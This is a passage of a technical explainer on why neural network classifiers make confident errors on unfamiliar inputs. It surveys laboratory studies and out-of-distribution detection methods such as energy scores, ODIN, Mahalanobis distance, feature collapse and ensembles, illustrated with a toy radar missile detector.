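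The impossibility results cover all sources, or very large families of them, so they do not rule out success against a smaller set. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) obtained such a success in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* by assuming that engineers have a clean sample of familiar inputs, a second sample with unfamiliar ones mixed in, and a known upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mixture. Engineers can then estimate how many of the unfamiliar inputs a threshold catches without having to identify any of them. Suppose the unfamiliar share is 5 percent, and a threshold flags 2 percent of the clean sample and 6 percent of the mixture. The familiar part of the mixture accounts for 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 of the 6 percentage points. The other 4.1 must come from the unfamiliar 5 percent, so the threshold catches about 82 percent of the unfamiliar inputs.

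The calculation works only for sources that have already contributed to the mixture. A sample from Thule's first four days of operation, before the moon rose in front of the radars, would have contained no moon echoes to use in an estimate.

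## Laboratory experiments on confident errors

The proofs do not determine how confident a trained network will be on the unfamiliar inputs it receives. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2014, mostly with image classifiers. Some searched for inputs that would fool a particular network. Others used noise, photographs or text that nobody had selected for its effect on the network. A moonrise is like these unselected inputs, because nobody chose it to fool a radar. A successful search shows that a network gives some input a confident wrong label, but not how often such inputs turn up. Only unselected inputs can be used to estimate that rate, and the estimate applies only to the collection they came from.

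### Images evolved to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two neural networks would classify with high confidence. The smaller network, LeNet, was trained to recognize the MNIST digits. AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled pictures. The search imitated evolution by starting with random images, altering them at random, and keeping the image that had received the highest confidence so far in each category.

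Each run against LeNet took fewer than 50 generations to produce an image for every digit. The images looked like static, but LeNet labeled them with at least 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59 percent, although the search reached 99 percent for 45 of the 1,000 categories. Nguyen and colleagues then generated images with a method that favored regular patterns, such as symmetry and repeated shapes. The median rose to 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

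Many of the patterned images contain some feature of their category. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that, to be assigned to a class, an image only needs the features that distinguish that class from the others. A classifier also divides all possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "baseball" may be much larger than the part containing photographs of baseballs.

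Some of these errors were specific to one network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for 64.4 percent of the evolved images, but both gave the same label with at least 99 percent confidence for only 6.1 percent. The search still found images with at least 90 percent average confidence for 231 categories when it was run against the average of three networks of different designs.

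Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the evolved images to the training data as an extra class. With LeNet, they repeated this 15 times, and each retrained network could still be fooled with 99.99 percent confidence. With AlexNet, a single round lowered the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The researchers suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. An extra class can therefore help a great deal against images made by the same process, at least when they look unlike the known classes.

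### Noise and unrelated pictures

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network on MNIST and larger residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then gave the networks random noise and images from other datasets, without searching for inputs that would produce confident errors. The table shows the mean softmax confidence on these unfamiliar inputs and the AUROC for using low confidence to detect them.

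| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
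| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |

The CIFAR-100 network's confidence on noise would have been 1 percent if it had spread its probability evenly over its 100 classes. All these networks used a smooth variant of the ReLU. The theorem about growing confidence does not cover this variant, so the problem also occurs in networks that don't use the ReLU.

The MNIST network's mean confidence was 86 percent both on real digits that it misread and on the other handwritten characters, so high confidence did not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the network got wrong.

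Hendrycks and Gimpel measured their highest mean confidence on text, using a network trained on Wall Street Journal articles to identify each word's part of speech. Its mean confidence was 81 percent on Twitter messages and 93 percent on weblogs, where the AUROC was only 61 percent. They note that the weblogs were unusually similar to the training data. Because the same parts of speech apply to weblogs, many of the network's labels may have been correct, so 93 percent is not a rate of confident errors.

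### Lower confidence on average

The same experiments also provide the main counterevidence. Every AUROC in the table is far above 50 percent, which means that unfamiliar images usually got lower confidence than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed softmax confidence as a baseline detector to compare more elaborate methods against.

A mean confidence of 83 percent and an AUROC of 99 percent are compatible because AUROC depends only on which input ranks higher. The MNIST network assigned very high confidence to uniform noise, but even higher confidence to nearly all the digits. A threshold set just below the usual confidence on digits would therefore catch most of the noise, although anyone who read 83 percent as near-certainty would be misled.

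Averages also hide the highest values. Suppose the toy missile detector gives only three levels of confidence, in these invented proportions:

| Softmax confidence | Share of familiar tracks | Share of unfamiliar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 70% |

Mean confidence is 97 percent on familiar tracks and 71 percent on unfamiliar ones. The AUROC for distinguishing the two by confidence is 90 percent, counting ties as half. Yet one in ten unfamiliar tracks gets 99.9 percent confidence, and no confidence threshold can separate these from familiar tracks with the same score. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar tracks also accepts 30 percent of unfamiliar ones.

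Real detectors have shown a similar pattern. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that 34.7 percent of unfamiliar images passed as familiar at that threshold before its method was applied. A warning station depends on the detector's confidence about the particular strange object it meets, so the average confidence over many others offers little protection. Repeated readings would not necessarily help, because a moonrise produces many similar echoes, and a detector that is confident about one of them would probably be confident about most.

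### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested both random inputs and inputs found by search. They bought 3D models of 30 objects that belong to ImageNet categories and might appear in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and used graphics software that could render each one from any angle. They gave the images to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It correctly labeled 83.23 percent of the ordinary views, with a mean confidence of 78 percent, so the artificial look of the images was not the main difficulty.

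With random rotations and positions, the share of correct labels fell to 3.09 percent for the median object. Confidence also fell. The median across objects was 21 percent for wrong labels and 41 percent for correct ones, so most errors were not confident. But errors with more than 70 percent confidence occurred throughout the range of poses, and for the median object they involved 240 different wrong labels.

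Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. Their best search had a median success rate of 92 percent and a median confidence of 41 percent in the target label. They also took random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 percent confidence and gave them to another network, ResNet-50. It misclassified 99.4 percent of them, only slightly more than the roughly 97 percent of random poses that Inception-v3 itself got wrong. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 27.7 percent of its errors, so comparing the two networks' outputs would have revealed many of them.

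The 97 percent does not measure the error rate in a car, because random sampling makes an upside-down bus as common as an upright one, and the objects appeared against a plain background. Each object also belonged to a known class, so a correct label was available.

Training on strange poses helped mostly with the objects used in training. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on images of 30 objects in such poses, its error rate fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent on those objects, but only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent on seven other objects from known classes.

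*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that the weakness persisted in newer systems. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, were still brittle, as were Claude 3.5 and GPT-4, which handle both images and text. Gemini 1.5 was an exception and performed very well. These results do not establish how confident the systems were when they failed. Newer versions of all three chat models have since been released.

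### Confidence as inputs shift gradually

Real sensors often change gradually, as a lens gets dirty or a receiver ages. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied this with one residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a deeper one trained on ImageNet. They distorted test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so they could compare confidence with accuracy.

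Their measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector labels 60 tracks with 95 percent confidence and gets 48 right, a gap of 15 points. It labels another 40 with 70 percent confidence and gets 30 right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it.

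The table gives quartiles of the ECE, in percentage points, across all the distorted versions. "Temperature" marks networks whose logits Ovadia and colleagues rescaled with a temperature tuned on undistorted pictures. An ensemble is an average over several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting weights.

| Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
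| CIFAR-10, temperature | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, temperature | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. The temperature correction worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones, so confidence that matches accuracy on familiar data may not match it on unfamiliar data. Ensembles did best overall, probably not because of their extra computation, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals.

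Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that had no correct label. They gave printed characters to LeNet networks trained on MNIST, and most of the seven methods they compared still produced high-confidence predictions. In another test, they trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and mixed in sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers with at least 90 percent confidence were correct, though that share depends on how many unknown bacteria are in the mixture. Nobody had selected these sequences to fool the classifiers, so the result is closer to the moonrise case than errors on inputs found by a search are.

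### Newer networks and large-scale pretraining

Engineers now often pretrain a network on a very large general collection of data before adapting it to a particular task. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin transformer) on classifying ImageNet photographs.

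The recent networks were underconfident on familiar photographs: they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8 percent and 3.8 points for the ViT. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, the ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks but rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift in the data usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together if a network starts out underconfident.

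The pattern held on ImageNet-A, a harder set, where calibration stayed stable in the recent networks and deteriorated badly in the older ones. But ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which puts the ResNet at a particular disadvantage.

Temperature correction can also remove the recent networks' caution. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 9.4 to 1.6 points. With EVA, however, it raised the ECE on strongly distorted photographs, by 1.8 points at the second-highest distortion strength and 3.4 points at the highest. Engineers who tune a detector's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar inputs may therefore remove the caution that would have protected it on shifted ones.

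It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, but so was the ViT, which behaved like the older networks. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of pretraining, design and training technique. They also tested only known classes, where the correct label was always available.

The results are worse on unknown classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and a newer version of ConvNeXt. Scores based on the logits, such as softmax confidence, had an average FPR95 above 60 percent. The unfamiliar images that passed as familiar did not necessarily get very high confidence, because the threshold has to be low enough to admit many familiar images that are hard to classify, such as photographs containing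 several ImageNet objects.

Li and colleagues found that larger networks and more pretraining data generally improved detection of unfamiliar images, but only slowly when those images resembled familiar ones. They examined networks up to DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. To test whether the network's internal features contained the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, they trained a linear classifier on labeled examples of both. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of 100 percent when the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes similar to those in ImageNet. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a more complex classifier might reduce it. Ordinary detection scores, computed without examples of the unfamiliar images, did worse.

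Close-up pictures of striped textures also remained difficult, although they seemed easy. Every logit-based score performed about as well as chance on them, and the network's uncertainty about them was indistinguishable from its uncertainty about ordinary photographs.

These figures do not give a single number for how much pretraining has reduced confident errors. The recent networks were better calibrated by a few percentage points on photographs of known objects under a moderate shift. Detection of unknown objects has improved, but many of them still get enough confidence to pass as familiar.

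### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. They can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of names, which users can change without retraining the model. This is called zero-shot classification. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.92 points for zero-shot classification of four unusual versions of ImageNet: sketches, artistic renditions, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. This is about the same as the ViT's ECE on ordinary photographs in the comparison by Hekler and colleagues, although the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

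The error varies more with the subject of the images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a zero-shot error that averaged 4.43 points over ten specialized collections but was 9.12 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT. In all these tests the correct class was among the options, so they do not measure confidence on unknown classes.

*OODBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence on unfamiliar inputs. It tested whether vision-language models could tell that an object in an everyday photograph or street scene belonged to a named category. Two widely used models, CLIP and BLIP2, rejected the correct category for some objects with high confidence. This error resembles a detector silently dismissing a new missile, although the categories in this test were ordinary. Large models that answer questions about pictures also scored significantly lower on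 the benchmark's hardest unfamiliar examples than on its familiar ones.

Users can also ask such a model to state its confidence in words or as a number. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that these statements were systematically too confident on visual reasoning problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about images step by step, had lower calibration errors than the other models. The problems were difficult but not necessarily unfamiliar, so the result is only indirect evidence of how confidently such a model would describe an unfamiliar object.

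### Pretraining outside everyday photographs

Hekler and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on medical images, adapting networks pretrained on ImageNet. When they distorted photographs of skin lesions, calibration errors rose along with classification errors in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error, but the favorable pattern seen on ImageNet had disappeared. They conclude that the earlier robustness probably came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than from the networks' design.

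A comparable problem appears in text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested BART, a pretrained language model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3 percent accurate on familiar pairs. But a threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95 percent of familiar pairs also accepted more than 92 percent of question-and-sentence pairs from a different task (the FPR95).

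Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, describe the same difficulty in data from industrial control systems. They treated half of the classes in each dataset as unknown and found that unknown inputs were hard to separate where their features overlapped with those of known classes. It is not clear that extra training on everyday photographs would remove such an overlap. For a radar, the relevant pretraining data would be many varied radar echoes.

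## How methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs work

Better pretraining has made confident errors on unfamiliar inputs less common but has not eliminated them, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to a classifier to estimate how unfamiliar each input is. They can compute the score from the classifier's outputs, from its internal activations, or from a separate model of familiar data.

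### Scores based on the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score, one minus the softmax confidence, works with any trained classifier but ignores the overall size of the logits. Suppose the toy detector outputs logits of 10 for "missile" and 5 for "harmless" on one track, and 5 and 0 on another. The gap is 5 each time, so both tracks get 99.3 percent confidence, although the first shows much more of the features the network associates with missiles.

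Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. For two classes with logits m and h, the energy is

E = −log(e^m + e^h)

and a higher energy means a less familiar input. The track with logits (10, 5) has an energy of −10.007, and the track with logits (5, 0) has an energy of −5.007. A threshold of −8 would therefore accept one and flag the other. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit, which comes to −0.007 for both tracks, so adding the largest logit cancels the difference. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A familiar photograph and a picture of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

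Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs should have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum used to compute energy. Training tends to have this effect but does not guarantee it, because the training penalty depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 20 to every logit of an input would change its energy by 20 and leave the penalty unchanged. They also describe energy as theoretically aligned with input density, but ordinary classifier training does not enforce that alignment.

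The energy score misses unfamiliar inputs that produce large logits. In the one-measurement ReLU network from the proofs, the training tracks had energies between −3.1 and −1.3. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the logits are 11 and 0 and the energy is −11, so this input scores as more familiar than any training track.

ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes two things. It divides the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000, and it shifts each measurement slightly in whichever direction raises the confidence:

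x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log confidence)

In one test on CIFAR-10, T was 1,000 and the shift ε was 0.0012. The shift tends to raise the model's confidence more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two confidence levels.

The effect of the temperature is easiest to see with three classes. Logits of (10, 4, −5) give an ordinary confidence of 99.75 percent, slightly less than the 99.82 percent for (7, 0, 0). At a very high temperature, the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. That distance is 7 for (10, 4, −5) and 4.7 for (7, 0, 0), so the order reverses. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies traced ODIN's success to this return from softmax scores to logits. The return is only partial, because subtracting 5 from every logit still doesn't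 change the score. With two classes, the ranking depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the temperature cannot change it. Any benefit to a missile-or-harmless detector would have to come from ODIN's small shift of the input.

ODIN also needs unfamiliar examples. Its developers chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection and tested the method on the remaining images. They report that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter much, which would help a station only if it has some unfamiliar examples.

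### Scores based on internal features

Before computing the logits, a network reduces each input to a list of internal numbers called features. An input with ordinary logits may still have unusual features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each known class. They compute an average for each class and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

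d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the input's list of features, μ the class average and Σ the covariance matrix.

Take two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

where a and b are the input's offsets from the class average. Let the average missile be at (2, 2) and the average harmless object at (−2, −2). If the two classes are equally common, the best classifier uses only the sum of the two features. The table shows its output for three tracks.

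| Features | Straight-line distance from average missile | d² | Probability of "missile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 99.99% |
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 4.4 | practically 100% |
| (4, 0) | 2.8 | 40 | 99.99% |

Missiles with a high value on one feature usually have a high value on the other. The tracks at (4, 4) and (4, 0) are the same straight-line distance from the average missile, but only the first fits this pattern. About 95 percent of missiles have a d² below 6, so a threshold of 6 would flag the track at (4, 0). The classifier labels that track with the same confidence as it labels the average missile.

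Lee and colleagues also combine distances from several layers of the network, because earlier layers often separate unfamiliar inputs better than the last layer. Engineers can add a new class by computing its average and updating the covariance, without retraining the network.

The Mahalanobis score fails if the classes are not bell-shaped. If missiles formed two separate clusters, short-range and long-range, their average would lie in the empty space between them, and an input at that point would score as perfectly familiar. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which such scores failed to separate some unfamiliar inputs, including simple synthetic ones, from familiar ones.

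*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) presents a method that doesn't assume the training features form a particular shape. It measures the distance from an input's features to the k-th nearest set of features in the training data, and treats a larger distance as less familiar. With k = 1, a single stray training track would make everything near it look familiar, while k = 5 requires five tracks nearby. The method needs no retraining, but it must store features from the training data and search them for every new input. It also rescales each list of features to length one, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) become identical. As a result, it treats an input as familiar if the only unusual thing about it is that all its features are ten times too strong.

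Bounding boxes, introduced in *Outside the Box* (2019), take less storage. As Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the original method, engineers split each class's training inputs into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster, which define a box. The monitor flags an input whose features lie outside every box for the predicted class. A box doesn't capture how the features vary together. In the example above, several thousand missile tracks would cover roughly −1.5 to 5.5 on each feature, so a single box would accept the strange track at (4, 0). Smaller clusters along the diagonal would give tighter boxes and could exclude it.

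Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a count of how many features fall outside a box, and use the lowest count among the boxes for the predicted class. They monitor several layers instead of one. Each box extends to the most extreme training input, so one bad example can enlarge it. To prevent this, they suggest that engineers may leave out training inputs that the network misclassified or labeled with low confidence.

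### Feature collapse

Scores based on features fail when the features do not record what makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose (2, 2) and (4, 0) are now the radar measurements of two tracks, and a network trained to separate missiles from harmless objects computes only their sum. Both tracks then have the single feature 4, so both have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the same nearest neighbors and the same boxes. The network loses no accuracy, because the sum is enough to separate the two classes.

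Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this effect feature collapse. In their example, two measurements normally stay within a few units of zero, and only the sign of the first determines the label. A network can therefore ignore the second, which gives an input of (1, 1000) the same features as many ordinary inputs. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second number means. A wildly abnormal value in a medical test should raise an alarm, but the surface temperature of a distant planet should not. The training data cannot determine which case applies. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) also notes that training may not reward a model for representing new features separately.

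*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows feature collapse in two dimensions. The researchers trained a network to separate two round clusters of points, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They also studied deep kernel learning, which places a distance-based model on top of a network's features, and proved that its training objective favors collapse. One such model, trained on CIFAR-10, classified 93.6 percent of familiar photographs correctly, but its AUROC for flagging pictures of house numbers was 49.8 percent, no better than chance. A version with constrained features reached 95.9 percent. The constraint probably does not account for the whole difference, because the two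 versions also used different network designs. Another model of the same kind had an AUROC of 87.6 percent even without the constraint, so the severity of collapse varies.

The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as a bi-Lipschitz condition, which for any two inputs x and y can be written as

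L · d(x, y) ≤ d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ U · d(x, y)

where d is a distance, f(x) stands for the features of x, and L and U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from getting the same features. The sum of two measurements violates it, because (2, 2) and (4, 0) are 2.8 units apart and their features are zero units apart.

Engineers can impose the condition approximately during training. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a penalty that keeps the output from changing too much or too little as the input changes. They acknowledge that collapse should still be mathematically possible in directions the penalty does not cover, and that they cannot fully explain why the penalty works. In 2021, they instead limited the size of each layer's weights and used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. *Training, Architecture,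 and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that most of the benefit came from the residual connections. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the features did not prevent collapse.

Once the features preserve distances, a simple score may be enough. In the 2020 method, each class has a central point, and the score is the distance from the input's features to the nearest central point. An input far from all of them gets a low value for every class. *probly* (2026) describes a related method that measures unfamiliarity by the density of the features and ambiguity between classes by the spread of the softmax probabilities. If engineers add a strange track and others like it to the training set, the density around it rises and it stops being unfamiliar, but a track halfway between two classes can stay ambiguous however many similar tracks they add.

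*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable measure of distance between inputs can be hard to choose when the inputs contain many measurements. For example, a radar might record a large change in echo strength that is irrelevant and a small change in frequency that matters a great deal. A network that preserved ordinary distances would emphasize the change in strength.

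Preserving distances also cannot supply features that the network never learned. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by truly new ones, and proposes scoring the part of an input that the familiar features don't explain. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the missing information may still be inside the network. For example, when a feature has a weight of 0.01, even an unusually high value of 6 adds only 0.06 to the logit. The COSTARR score uses the features both before and after the network multiplies them by its weights, so it can recover evidence that small weights suppressed, but not evidence that earlier layers discarded.

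### Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to change the training itself. In outlier exposure, engineers collect miscellaneous inputs that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, this differs from training on energy, which sets a target for the level of the logits. For the toy detector, the extra outlier-exposure penalty on an outlier is

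−½ · [log P(missile) + log P(harmless)]

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the network assigns 50 percent to each of the two classes. If the network labels the outlier "missile, 99.3 percent", the penalty is 2.5, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Liu and colleagues use energy instead, penalizing familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. Suppose the limits are −9 for familiar tracks and −6 for outliers. A familiar track with logits (10, 5) has an energy of −10.0 and incurs no penalty. An outlier with logits (8, 3) has an energy of −8.0, which is 2 below its limit, so the penalty is the square of that difference, about 4. Training then lowers the outlier's logits, though its 99.3 percent confidence might not change. They trained an already trained network this way for ten more passes through the training data.

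Both methods need outliers at training time, and researchers disagree about whether this training helps a network detect other kinds of outliers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers can only hope it carries over to new kinds of unfamiliar input, and that in practice it does not. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it sometimes does. They trained on a broad collection of internet images, and detection improved on six other collections. But those six contained pictures of scenes, textures and numbers, and the training images probably included similar ones.

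### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and learned confidence

Engineers can also compare the answers of several networks. The ensembles and Bayesian networks described earlier produce a set of probabilities for each input. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less compute, runs the same network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) cites the objection that Monte Carlo dropout measures the risk inherent in the data, not the network's uncertainty.

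Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compare two standard scores. Both start from entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

H = −Σ p · log p

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, so it measures how much the networks disagree. The table shows both for three invented tracks.

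| Individual networks' probability of "missile" | Predictive entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| half 99%, half 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| all 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When all the networks give 50 percent, they agree that the track is ambiguous. When half give 99 percent and half give 1 percent, the average is also 50 percent, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a track. When all of them wrongly give 99 percent to an unfamiliar track, the uncertainty of the average and the disagreement are both low, so the error is not flagged.

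This last case occurs even in very simple tests. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble on two crescent-shaped clusters of points. Its predictions were uncertain along the boundary between the classes but certain almost everywhere else, including far from the data, because its members were too similar. Ensembles also need several complete training runs. For their Bayesian scores, Raina and Schmah averaged 500 sampled networks. They found that logit-based scores computed from the averaged logits generally worked better than either entropy score. Mutual information was especially weak when they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of only 56 percent on pictures of textures.

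DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train a single network to estimate its own reliability. Besides the class probabilities, it outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure mixes the network's probabilities p with the correct answer y:

p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

With a low c, the network gets most of the correct answer as a hint, but it also incurs a penalty of −λ · log c. For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and a training track is a missile. If the network gives "missile" only 20 percent, the total loss is 1.61 at c = 1 and 0.86 at c = 0.5, so the hint reduces the loss. If the network gives "missile" 95 percent, the total loss is 0.05 at c = 1 and 0.37 at c = 0.5, so the hint increases it. Training therefore lowers c for inputs that the network tends to get wrong. After training, engineers flag inputs with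 a low c.

The method needs no unfamiliar examples, but the network must misclassify some of its training examples. A large network can memorize a small training set and stop making mistakes on it, after which c no longer carries useful information, so DeVries and Taylor distort the training images to create harder cases. They also give hints only half the time, to discourage the network from relying on them. Because c represents the difficulty of familiar inputs, an unfamiliar input can still get a c close to 1 if it resembles easy familiar ones or differs from everything the network has ever misclassified.

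### Anomaly detection without classes

One-class methods draw a boundary around examples of normal data. A simple version fits the smallest sphere, with center c and radius R, that contains nearly all the normal inputs, and the OOD score is

‖f − c‖² − R²

where f again stands for the features. A sphere around both the missiles and the harmless objects in the Mahalanobis example would be centered at (0, 0), and it would have to include (2, −2), which is as far from the center as the two class averages but belongs to neither class. One-class support vector machines can draw more flexible boundaries. If a neural network computes the features, its designers must also stop it from giving every input the same features, since that would produce a perfectly small sphere that contains everything.

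Reconstruction methods fit a model that compresses normal inputs and then restores them. The score is the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction r(x), which assumes that the model will restore unfamiliar inputs badly. Suppose the model stores only the average of two measurements and restores both as that average. A normal track at (4, 4) comes back unchanged, and an unfamiliar track at (4, 0) comes back as (2, 2), with an error of 8. But a track at (40, 40) also comes back unchanged, although it is far from every normal track. Reconstruction therefore misses unfamiliar inputs that follow the same regularities as the normal data, or that are simple enough to compress. Hendrycks and Gimpel combined reconstruction quality with a classifier and beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but not all.

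A third approach uses generative models, which estimate the density of normal inputs and score each new input by its negative log likelihood, −log p(x). Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that this can fail badly, because models trained on one collection of images gave higher likelihoods to a different, simpler one, as in the earlier case of models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this finding showed that "simply measuring the likelihood under the data distribution does not work".

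Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a familiar image contains 3,072 independent numbers, the size of a small color image, each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simpler source produces numbers with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. Under a perfect model of the familiar images, the average log density is −1.42 for each number from a familiar image and −0.92 for each number from the simpler source. Over the whole image, the simpler source's total log density is therefore about 1,500 higher on average, which is the typicality problem described earlier.

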